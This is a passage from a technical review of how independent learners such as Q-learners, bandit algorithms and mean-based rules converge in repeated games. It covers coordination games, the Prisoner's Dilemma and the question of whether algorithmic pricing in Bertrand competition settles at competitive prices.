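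Wunder and colleagues' convergence result for constant-step learners covers this game, but it does not determine which equilibrium they reach.

### Independent and joint-action learners

Claus and Boutilier studied players using softmax choice with a falling temperature in games where both always receive the same payoff. In the simplest game, each player gets 10 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If independent learners only explored at random, each learner's values for both actions would approach 5, and chance might leave the two learners preferring different actions. Under softmax choice, a player who happens to value one action more plays it more often, which makes that action more rewarding for the other player too.

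In 100 trials, independent learners coordinated quickly and reached each equilibrium about half the time. Joint-action learners, who also see the partner's actions, were only slightly faster. They choose actions by their average payoff against the partner's past play, which is roughly what an independent learner's action values measure.

A second game adds a penalty k for one kind of mismatch:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
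|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 10 | 0 | −k |
| Row plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row plays 3 | −k | 0 | 10 |

If the partner chooses at random, actions 1 and 3 average (10 − k)/3 and action 2 averages 2/3. Action 2 therefore looks best when k exceeds 8, although its equilibrium payoff is only 2. Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty k from 0 to 100 and found that larger penalties made the players less likely to reach a payoff of 10. They plot these results only for joint-action learners, but state that independent learners follow the same pattern.

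In their "climbing game", players reach an equilibrium by a detour:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Action 3 has the highest average payoff against random play for both players, so they start at (3,3). Row then discovers that action 2 gives 6, and once row has switched, column discovers that its own action 2 gives 7. They stay at (2,2) and never find the payoff of 11, because when either player tries action 1 alone, both receive 37 less than usual.

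Claus and Boutilier state a theorem that both kinds of learner converge to a pure equilibrium in such games if exploration fades but never stops. They argue informally that a pair of actions that is not an equilibrium cannot last, because a player who explores alone will find a better reply. Leaving an equilibrium takes a dense series of exploratory trials, which becomes less likely as exploration fades. Because the players share a payoff, every switch to a better reply raises it for both, so a sequence of such switches cannot return to its starting point.

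However, Chapman, Leslie and colleagues (2013) point out in *Convergent Learning Algorithms for Unknown Reward Games* that Claus and Boutilier's work relies on experiments and does not prove convergence to equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier also warn that convergence may be slow, because each step of the climb needs exploration, which becomes rarer over time, and new payoffs must outweigh a growing number of old ones.

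Joint-action learners can improve their chances of reaching the best equilibrium by giving extra weight to the highest payoff an action could bring if the partner matched it. In the penalty game, players who combined this optimism with beliefs about what the partner would do always reached an equilibrium worth 10. Players who were optimistic but ignored those beliefs did badly because they could not coordinate on one of the two equilibria with that payoff. Independent learners keep no record of the best joint payoff, so they cannot use this method directly.

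### Players with a short memory

*Convergence of independent adaptive learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2007) studies independent learners who remember only their last m actions and payoffs. In each round, a player draws K of these records at random, averages the payoffs for each action in the sample, and plays the action with the higher average. An action missing from the sample is given an average of minus infinity. The player also explores, but less often over time.

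According to the abstract, such players converge to pure equilibria "if they exist", but the theorem also requires the game to be weakly acyclic. In a weakly acyclic game, the players can reach a strict equilibrium from every pair of actions by switching to best replies one player at a time. The sample size K must also be at most m/(L + 2), where m is the memory length and L is the number of switches needed from the least favorable pair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, L is 2, so a sample can contain at most a quarter of the memory.

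Every two-by-two game without ties that has a pure equilibrium is weakly acyclic, so the difference matters only in larger games. Suppose we add to Matching Pennies a third action that pays each player 1 if both choose it and 0 if only one does. Both players choosing the third action is a strict equilibrium, but best replies starting from heads or tails never lead to it. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2006 that players who observe each other's actions can always find a pure equilibrium if one exists, using randomization and a memory of two rounds. A memory of one round is not enough.

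The Prisoner's Dilemma is weakly acyclic, yet constant-step Q-learners can cycle in it because their estimate of the value of cooperation is out of date. Melo and Lopes's method discards payoffs after m rounds, so an estimate cannot stay out of date for long.

Melo and Lopes's proof has a gap. It relies on a 1993 theorem by Young about players who know their payoffs and see the opponent's actions. Only strict equilibria perpetuate themselves among such players, but any pair of actions can do so when players see only their own noisy payoffs. If two players remember only joint cooperation, defection never appears in their samples, and they keep cooperating until one of them explores. Melo and Lopes argue that such errors die out because the players play equilibria more and more often, but that is what they set out to prove. They also apply Young's result to exploration that fades over time.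 Chapman and colleagues, who say they were the first to prove this step, proved it for players who observe each other's actions.

The conclusion still holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma if payoffs have no noise, K is at least 2, and the exploration probability falls like 1/t. Starting from joint cooperation, one trial of defection gives row 4 instead of 3, which can make row switch. A single trial can then make column switch too, since defection gives column 1 and cooperation now gives 0. Leaving joint defection requires at least two trials within m rounds, because a lone trial of cooperation gives 0 instead of 1. At this rate of exploration, each player explores infinitely often, but two trials occur within m rounds of each other only finitely many times, so the players eventually defect for good. The same argument works in other weakly acyclic games without ties.

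This argument fails when payoffs are noisy. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the own-action gap is 1 and each sample contains ten records. A single trial of the inferior action then looks better than the usual action about 17% of the time. Because the players never stop exploring, they would keep leaving the equilibrium. Chapman and colleagues describe a 2009 method by Marden and colleagues that tolerates noise in weakly acyclic games by alternating between exploration and exploitation. The user must choose the length of the exploration phase and several tolerances to suit the game, and the method may not converge if these settings are wrong.

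Melo and Lopes simulated 1,000 runs of 900 rounds for each of several games:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every run ended in joint defection.
- In a game where each player preferred a different equilibrium, each equilibrium was the outcome in about half the runs.
- In a game with four actions, the players received 1 for agreeing on action 1 or 4, 0.9 for agreeing on action 2 or 3, and 0.75 for disagreeing. The better equilibria each attracted 37.5% of runs and the poorer ones 12.5%.

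Another test used a zero-sum game with no pure equilibrium, in which the column player loses 5 to the row player at (1,1), 20 at (2,2) and nothing otherwise. Play settled at (1,1), even though the column player could have avoided its loss by switching to action 2. This probably happened because exploration had almost stopped, so the players' memory of past play led them to repeat it, which reinforced that memory.

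### Lock-in without exploration

If players never explore, they can get stuck at any pair of actions. Suppose two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma try each action once, in random order, and from then on always play the one with the higher average payoff. If they use the same order, each receives 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so both cooperate forever. If they use opposite orders, each receives 0 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Both then defect forever, because the average for defection falls towards 1 but stays above 0. Without noise, half of all pairs of players end in joint cooperation, which is not an equilibrium.

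Sykulski, Adams and Jennings, in *Exploitation by Exploration*, simulated 100,000 games of 50 rounds that started in this way. With little noise, around half of the games ended in joint defection and many of the others in joint cooperation. Their main results are for players who see each other's actions, but greedy independent learners behaved almost identically.

They also sketch a proof that in any two-by-two game without ties, such players can lock into any of the four pairs of actions. At least two of these pairs are not equilibria. For (1,1), the argument runs as follows:

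1. The noise is normally distributed, so there is a positive probability that row underestimates action 2 and values it at some amount δ below A_11.
2. Row then plays action 1, whose payoffs average A_11. Added up, their differences from row's estimate for action 2 form a random walk that drifts upwards by δ per round.
3. A random walk with upward drift has a positive probability of never falling below zero. If it never does, row never switches.
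4. The same is true for column, whose noise is independent of row's, so there is a positive probability that both players stay at (1,1) forever.

Sykulski and colleagues give e^(−2δ²) as a lower bound on the probability in the third step. This cannot be right, because a larger gap should make a switch less likely, whereas the formula falls as δ grows. However, the proof only needs the probability to be positive. The proof carries over to independent learners, since the value of an action they have abandoned never changes.

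A player who explores can profit from a greedy opponent's rigidity. In simulations of Matching Pennies, a player who chose its apparently worse action in some rounds, but fewer than half, earned a positive average payoff against a greedy player.

### Equilibria that exploration removes

A small amount of exploration leaves strict equilibria in place, but it can remove equilibria in which a player is indifferent between two actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example in which both players always receive the same payoff:

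| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row plays 2 | 1 | 1 |

The pairs (1,1), (2,1) and (2,2) are all equilibria with a payoff of 1. But row's action 1 is weakly dominated, meaning that its payoff is never higher than action 2's and is sometimes lower. If column plays action 2 in 1% of rounds, row averages 0.99 from action 1 and 1.00 from action 2, so it has a reason to leave (1,1). Column's action 2 is also weakly dominated, so column has a reason to leave (2,2) when row explores, and (2,1) is the only equilibrium that exploration gives neither player a reason to leave.

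An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each player's strategy is still a best reply when the opponent makes random mistakes, for some sequence of mistake probabilities that shrinks to zero. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) notes that in two-player games, this requirement excludes every weakly dominated strategy.

How quickly a learner notices the difference depends on the noise. Without noise, a player who averages its payoffs notices after a single payoff of 0, because the average for action 1 then stays below 1 forever. With noise of variance 1, a difference of 0.01 equals one standard error only after about 10,000 plays of the rarer action. If row tries that action in 1% of rounds, this takes a million rounds. A learner with a constant step of 0.1 never reaches this precision, because its values fluctuate by much more than 0.01.

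Fading exploration may not be enough either. If the frequency of column's trials falls as 1/t, their effect on row's average for action 1 shrinks like (ln t)/t. The noise in that average shrinks no faster than 1/√t, so it eventually hides the effect.

Persistent noise can also favor one strict equilibrium over another. The same work analyzes a stag hunt in which two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt the stag. A hare hunter always earns 3, and a lone stag hunter earns 1. One hunter at a time reconsiders its choice using softmax, knowing each action's payoff against the partner's current action. At a temperature of 0.5, both hunt hares 85% of the time, and at 0.1 they do so more than 99.99% of the time. Compared with hunting hares, hunting the stag earns 1 more if the partner also hunts it but 2 less otherwise, so the hare equilibrium withstands mistakes better.

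The example doesn't prove the conclusion that independent learners who keep exploring will select the safer equilibrium, because they don't know what payoff each action would give. In the two-by-two game with the penalty k, for instance, ε-greedy players who average their payoffs can remain at either equilibrium for a very long time.

### Changing strategies slowly

In most of these cases, players misjudge their actions because the opponent changes while they are learning. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, avoid this by dividing play into long batches. The method works as follows:

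1. During a batch, each player keeps its strategy fixed. It plays ε-greedily according to its acting values.
2. Meanwhile, it learns a second set of values from the payoffs it receives.
3. At the end of the batch, it moves its acting values a fraction α of the way towards the new ones with probability 1 − λ. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged.

The players learn the second set of values using Expected SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that accounts for the player continuing to explore. In a matrix game without memory, the future is the same whichever action a player chooses, so the method essentially averages the payoffs within a batch.

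Because the opponent's strategy is fixed and the players explore separately, each action's average payoff approaches its true payoff against that strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection therefore looks better than cooperation after every long enough batch, which removes the cause of the Q-learning cycles.

The chance of not updating, λ, prevents another kind of cycle. Suppose two players earn 10 for matching and currently choose different actions. If both switched to their best reply after every batch, they would swap actions forever, but they match once one switches while the other doesn't.

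Martucci and colleagues prove convergence for games that are weakly acyclic when best replies take exploration into account. For any probability below 1, there is a batch length for which, from some point on, the players are at an equilibrium in each batch with at least that probability. This is weaker than convergence with probability 1, because a misleading batch can still move the players away. At the equilibrium, each player's greedy action is the best reply to an opponent who keeps exploring. The method does not require a small exploration rate, unlike an earlier one by Arslan and Yüksel.

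The proof first shows that long batches make each player rank its actions correctly. It then considers a series of batches in which only one player updates, until it has switched to its best reply. The players can reach an equilibrium through a finite number of such switches, so they have a positive probability of reaching one in every block of a certain number of batches.

That probability can be tiny. With α = 0.1, a player needs 29 updates to bring a value from a distance of 10 to within 0.5 of its target. If λ = 0.5, the probability that one player updates 29 times in a row while the other never does is about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁷. The players will usually settle through less orderly sequences of updates, so the proof gives no realistic estimate of how long they need.

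When there are several equilibria, α affects which one the players reach. In the game at the start of this section, suppose row ranks action 1 higher and column ranks action 2 higher. The first player to switch determines which equilibrium they reach. Ignoring exploration, column would gain 10 by switching to action 1, and row would gain 6 + k by switching to action 2. If both update slowly, the player with more to gain usually changes its ranking first, because its values move faster.

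Martucci and colleagues derive a formula for such races when α and λ are close to zero, assuming that the initial leads of the preferred actions are spread evenly over the same range. In this game, the good equilibrium is reached if column switches first. The formula gives this a 70% chance without a penalty and a 31% chance with a penalty of 10. The two equilibria are equally likely at k = 4, the same threshold as after long random exploration. If the players jumped directly to their best replies, the chance of reaching the good equilibrium would be 50% whatever the penalty.

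Martucci and colleagues apply the formula to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players remember whether both cooperated in the last round. For some payoffs, exploration rates and weights on the future, there are two equilibria. In one, both players always prefer to defect. In the other, called Grim Trigger, they prefer to cooperate only if both cooperated in the last round.

Players who jump to their best replies reach Grim Trigger with 25% probability. With slower updates, the probability ranges from 6% to 75%, depending on the payoffs and learning parameters. In one simulated setting, it rose by nearly 150% as α approached zero. However, slower updates make Grim Trigger less likely where the value differences favor defection. The simulations used exact values instead of estimates from batches, so they do not show how payoff noise would affect which equilibrium the players reach.

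## Price competition: what carries over to games with many actions

Most of the results so far concern games with two actions per player. A seller can choose among many prices, and the best one usually depends on what its rival charges. In the simplest model of this, Bertrand competition, two sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheaper one.

Suppose each seller has no costs and can charge $1, $2, $3, $4 or $5. If the lower price is p dollars, 10 − p customers buy. The cheaper seller serves all of them, and sellers with equal prices serve half each. A seller's profit is then:

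| Own price | Rival charges $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| $2 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| $3 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 | 21 | 21 |
| $4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| $5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |

In the only equilibrium, both sellers charge $1 and earn 4.5 each. This equilibrium is strict, because a seller who raised its price alone would earn nothing. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both would earn more if they cooperated, up to 12.5 each if both charged $5.

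No price is obviously dominant. Charging $1 can earn as little as 4.5, while charging $4 can earn 24. No price is even dominant, because the best reply to any price above $1 is to charge a dollar less. The argument that guaranteed convergence for Thompson samplers therefore does not apply.

The type of game also depends on the price grid. If the sellers could charge only $4 or $5, they would face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they could charge only $1 or $5, a seller whose rival charged $5 would earn 12.5 by matching that price but only 9 by undercutting it, so both charging $5 would be a second strict equilibrium.

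### Eliminating prices step by step

No price is dominant, but $5 is never a best reply. It earns money only if the rival also charges $5, and $4 would then earn almost twice as much. If the rival never charges $5, a seller does better with $1, which always earns at least 4.5. Once neither seller charges $5, the same reasoning rules out $4, then $3, then $2.

Sellers who do not know the payoffs cannot reason in this way, but some learning rules lead them to the same result. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) prove this for mean-based rules in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*. These rules are defined using the average payoff each action would have earned over all past rounds, including rounds in which the player chose something else. A rule is mean-based if, in round t, it chooses an action with probability at most g_t whenever that action's average is more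 than g_t below another's, where g_t shrinks to zero over time.

These averages can differ from empirical means. In the matched history of the Prisoner's Dilemma described at the start, the empirical means were 2.7 for cooperation and 1.3 for defection. Cooperation would have averaged 1.5 and defection 2.5 against the column player's actions over all 100 rounds. An ε-greedy player with this history would usually cooperate, so its rule is not mean-based.

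Exp3 can be mean-based with bandit feedback, but only if it reduces its exploration and learning rates suitably. A player using it adds up importance-weighted payoff estimates, favors actions with high totals and sometimes explores at random.

In the five-price game, the average payoff from $5 is at least 2.65 below that of the best price, whatever the rival has done so far. Once g_t is below 2.65, both sellers rarely charge $5. As these rounds come to make up most of the average, $4 also falls behind the best price by a fixed margin. The process continues until both sellers almost always charge $1.

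Bichler and colleagues prove that in every finite game, if all players use mean-based rules, the share of rounds in which everyone plays an action that survives the elimination approaches 1 with probability 1. If only one combination of actions survives, the players' strategies also converge to it. The theorem allows bounded payoff noise and players who start at different times. It establishes convergence in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only defection survives, but not in Matching Pennies or in games with several strict equilibria, where the elimination leaves more than one action per player.

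The result for prices depends on demand:

- If the cheapest seller takes the whole market and all sellers have the same costs, only the lowest price above cost survives. The grid must be fine enough to make undercutting profitable.
- If demand is linear, so that a seller with a higher price loses only some of its customers, at most two neighboring prices survive. They lie on either side of the equilibrium price of the game without a grid.
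- For logit demand, a standard model of customers who choose between similar products, Bichler and colleagues have no proof, but their calculations suggest the same pattern as for linear demand.

With linear demand, the elimination removes both the lowest and the highest prices at each step. In the market of Hansen and colleagues, a seller's best reply to a rival's average price p′ is 0.267 + p′/3. If the sellers can choose any multiple of 0.05 from 0 to 1, their best replies lie between 0.25 and 0.60. The best replies to prices in that range lie between 0.35 and 0.45, and one more step leaves only the equilibrium price of 0.40.

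### Low regret is not enough

A no-regret guarantee alone would allow much higher prices. Suppose the two sellers in the five-price game always charge the same price as each other, $1 in 20% of rounds, $2 in 60% and $5 in 20%. Each earns an average of 8.2 per round. The best fixed price against this rival, $1, would have averaged 8.1, so neither seller has any regret.

*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that two sellers with equal costs can sustain high prices without regret whenever demand does not rise with price. In the examples they computed, the best such outcomes reached about 37% of the monopoly profit. They stress that the result shows high prices are possible, but does not show that any particular rule will produce them.

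Two mean-based sellers could not keep up the pattern in the example. Over all rounds, $5 would have averaged only 2.5, compared with 8.1 for $1, so they would soon stop charging $5.

Requiring sellers to have no swap regret also rules out the pattern. A seller has no swap regret if it could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. Here, replacing $5 with $4 would have earned 24 instead of 12.5 in a fifth of the rounds. Maiti and colleagues prove that two sellers without swap regret always drive prices down. This guarantee fails if one of the sellers merely has no ordinary regret.

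### How long the elimination can take

The theorem for mean-based rules does not say how many rounds the sellers need. A simple example suggests that the number can be large. Suppose both sellers charge $5 for 1,000 rounds and afterwards always choose the price that would have earned the most so far. They then lower their prices on the following schedule:

| Price both charge | Number of rounds |
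|---|---|
| $5 | 1,000 |
| $4 | 333 |
| $3 | 1,212 |
| $2 | 17,818 |
| $1 | all later rounds |

The last step, from $2 to $1, takes longest because switching would raise a seller's profit by only 1, from 8 to 9, while both charge $2. In each of the 2,545 earlier rounds, $2 would have earned 7 more than $1, and the sellers switch only after $1 has made up this entire lead. The length of each phase is proportional to the length of the first, so after a million rounds at $5, the sellers would need about 19 million more to reach $1.

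The proof allows for even slower progress. In this game, its schedule multiplies the elapsed time by at least 88 for each eliminated price, or about 60 million for all four. These factors cover the worst case, so they do not predict how long real learners would take.

### Which simulated sellers kept prices high

Bichler and colleagues also simulated rules that their theorem does not cover. They used five markets with two sellers, including two markets with unequal costs, and gave each seller 21 prices. Most simulations lasted 250,000 rounds, with ten runs for each pair of rules. The main results were as follows:

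| Sellers | Prices at the end |
|---|---|
| Two ε-greedy | Near equilibrium |
| Two Thompson samplers | Near equilibrium |
| Two Exp3 with fixed exploration | Near equilibrium |
| Two UCB-tuned | Above equilibrium, with large differences between runs |
| UCB-tuned and ε-greedy | Slightly above equilibrium |
| UCB-tuned and UCB1 | Clearly above equilibrium |
| Two Q-learners with memory | Above equilibrium |

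With linear demand, Exp3 sellers approached the equilibrium after roughly 50,000 rounds, and Thompson samplers needed fewer. The version of Exp3 that the theorem covers was much slower, because it reduces its exploration very gradually. Bichler and colleagues consider it impractical, so most of the Exp3 simulations use a version that the theorem does not cover.

The runs with Thompson sampling are stronger evidence than the two Prisoner's Dilemma runs of Chen and colleagues that learners can converge when no action is obviously dominant. These runs cover several kinds of demand and many more prices, but they do not prove that convergence is certain.

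The result for UCB fits the earlier explanation that sellers with the same deterministic rule explore in lockstep, as Douglas and colleagues found. The only randomness in these runs came from how sellers broke ties. Prices rose and fell erratically instead of settling at one high level, but the average stayed above the equilibrium. Prices were also high when UCB-tuned played against UCB1, a simpler version of the same method, so the two programs need not be identical for this to happen.

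Prices fell as the number of sellers grew. Groups of UCB sellers still charged more than the equilibrium price with up to ten competitors, but the excess shrank as the group grew. In a market with ten sellers, some using UCB and the rest Exp3, prices were high only when most of the sellers used UCB.

The Q-learners played for 3 million rounds with logit demand and saw both sellers' previous prices. Their prices rose late and abruptly, probably once exploration had become rare. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that Q-learners in a similar market keep prices high by punishing a price cut and then gradually returning to cooperation, which sellers without memory cannot do.

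Bichler and colleagues conclude that people often overstate the risk of algorithmic collusion, but two of their own experiments make this less certain. In one, a seller was alone in the market for 50,000 rounds before a rival entered. After 200,000 more rounds, neither Exp3 sellers nor Thompson samplers had fully returned to the competitive price. The other experiment used a model of the American cereal market with 24 products. Thompson samplers that maximized their firm's total profit ended with high prices in about half of the runs in one local market, even after 500,000 rounds. Bichler and colleagues suspect that slow convergence explains both results.

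For customers, slow convergence may be as harmful as no convergence. Bichler and colleagues cite a report that the price of the average Amazon product changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that pace, 250,000 rounds would take almost five years. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, also note that studies of algorithmic collusion often rely on long learning periods and on sellers with the same settings.

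### Q-learners without memory

Xu and Zhao show how far apart the eventual outcome and the visible one can be. Their sellers use Q-learning with a constant step and keep one value per price. The theory covers symmetric two-player games that meet four conditions:

- Both sellers earn more at a higher common price.
- The seller with the higher price always receives the same low payoff.
- From every common price except the lowest, some lower price is a profitable deviation.
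- A higher rival price never reduces a seller's profit.

The five-price game meets these conditions, and so does the Prisoner's Dilemma if defection counts as the lower price. The only pure equilibrium is for both players to choose the lowest price.

Without exploration, the sellers always settle on a common price, but it can be any price on the grid. Suppose both charge $5 and ignore the future, so that the value of $5 is 12.5. If all other values are lower, neither seller ever tries another price. Different prices cannot last, because the more expensive seller earns nothing and the value of its price falls until it is below the value of $1, which never pays less than 4.5.

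Exploration breaks up every shared price except the lowest. Suppose both sellers charge $5, and one of them, learning with a step size of 0.1, estimates that charging $4 pays 5. Each trial of $4 actually pays 24, so after five trials the estimate reaches 12.8 and the seller switches to $4. Its rival now earns nothing at $5 and must change its price too.

When both sellers charge $1 and have correct values for the other prices, a single trial of a higher price earns nothing and leaves both at $1. They move away from this state only if both explore at nearly the same time. If each explores with a small probability ε, the probability of this happening in a given round is of order ε², compared with order ε for a single trial. Xu and Zhao prove that as ε approaches zero, the long-run share of time the sellers spend away from the equilibrium also approaches zero.

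This theorem takes the limit as the number of rounds goes to infinity, and then the limit as exploration becomes rare. If exploration instead stops after a fixed number of rounds, the sellers can stay at a high price forever.

The path to the equilibrium is also less direct than repeated undercutting suggests, because Q-learning adds the weighted highest value to every payoff. With a weight of 0.9 on the next round, the value of charging $5 together is 12.5/(1 − 0.9) = 125. A trial of $1 then moves that price's value towards 9 + 0.9 × 125 = 121.5, although charging $1 together forever is worth only 45. If later undercutting lowers the other values far enough, both sellers may switch to $1, earn little and go back to a higher price.

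Prices can therefore rise and fall in cycles, so the proof tracks values instead of prices. When a seller adopts a price and later abandons it, the value of that price must have fallen in between. If only one seller explores for long enough, each cycle lowers the other seller's inflated values until that seller permanently prefers $1. Such a period is always possible, but in ordinary play both sellers explore, and new trials of unprofitable prices inflate the values again.

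### How long high prices last

Xu and Zhao measured convergence time in units of 1/ε rounds, the average wait between one seller's exploratory moves. They simulated two sellers with 100 prices, starting from values as high as the payoffs allowed, which makes convergence harder. Across 960 combinations of learning parameters, the median time was about 1,700 units. In 7% of them, the sellers had not reached the equilibrium when the simulation ended, and the longest recorded time was 6.1 billion units.

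To explain these differences, Xu and Zhao treat learning as a random walk towards the equilibrium. Trying a profitable price moves the sellers forwards, and trying an unprofitable one moves them back. The expected time to reach the equilibrium grows roughly in proportion to the distance if forward steps are more likely, and exponentially if backward steps are.

Putting their estimates into the formula for a random walk gives the following approximate times for a step of 0.1:

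| Weight on the next round | Time in units of 1/ε | Rounds if ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 600 | 600,000 |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 0.75 | 600,000 | 600 million |
| 0.9 | 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ |

At one price change every ten minutes, the sellers would need about 11 years with a weight of 0.25 and 11,000 years with a weight of 0.75. The last row is extrapolated far beyond the simulated range, so only its rough size is meaningful. Since these sellers have no memory, their current price does not affect their opportunities in the next round. A positive weight therefore slows them down without helping them choose a better price.

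A smaller step can sometimes speed up learning. With a weight of 0.75, convergence time rises as the step shrinks, then drops sharply, then rises again. The drop occurs because a smaller step also weakens the inflation of values, which lets the forward steps prevail.

Convergence is much faster if one seller avoids unprofitable trials. When one seller explored at random and the other tried only best replies, the median convergence time fell to 57 units and the longest to about 5,100. Even when one seller did not explore, the longest time was about 140,000 units.

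This may explain Lambin's finding, cited by Xu and Zhao, that Q-learners reach the equilibrium if one enters the market after the other has stopped exploring. Late entry had the opposite effect in simulations by Bichler and colleagues, where the first seller's experience as a monopolist kept prices high. One likely reason for the difference is that Q-learners with a constant step size gradually forget old profits, while Thompson samplers and Exp3 sellers give them full weight.

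Xu and Zhao also return to the investment version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for which the smooth model of Banchio and Mantegazza predicts more cooperation when exploration is rarer. With a step of 0.05 and a growth factor g of up to 1.6, they found less cooperation when they cut ε from 0.1 to 0.00001. However, the runs at the lower ε lasted a billion rounds, compared with 100,000 for the others. In the first 100,000 rounds at the lower ε, each player would have made only about one exploratory draw.

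The theorem also requires sellers to explore so that the probability of trying any price shrinks in proportion to ε, however poor that price looks. Softmax exploration with a falling temperature violates this, because sellers try a price exponentially less often the further its value is below that of the best price. Xu and Zhao cite a proof by Dolgopolov that, with this kind of exploration, joint cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be the long-run outcome for some payoffs.

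Xu and Zhao assume that each pair of prices always gives the same profits, so sellers who have settled on a common price can leave it only by exploring. If profits are noisy and the step size is constant, a run of unlucky sales could also make a seller change its price. Counting exploratory moves would then no longer show which prices last longest.
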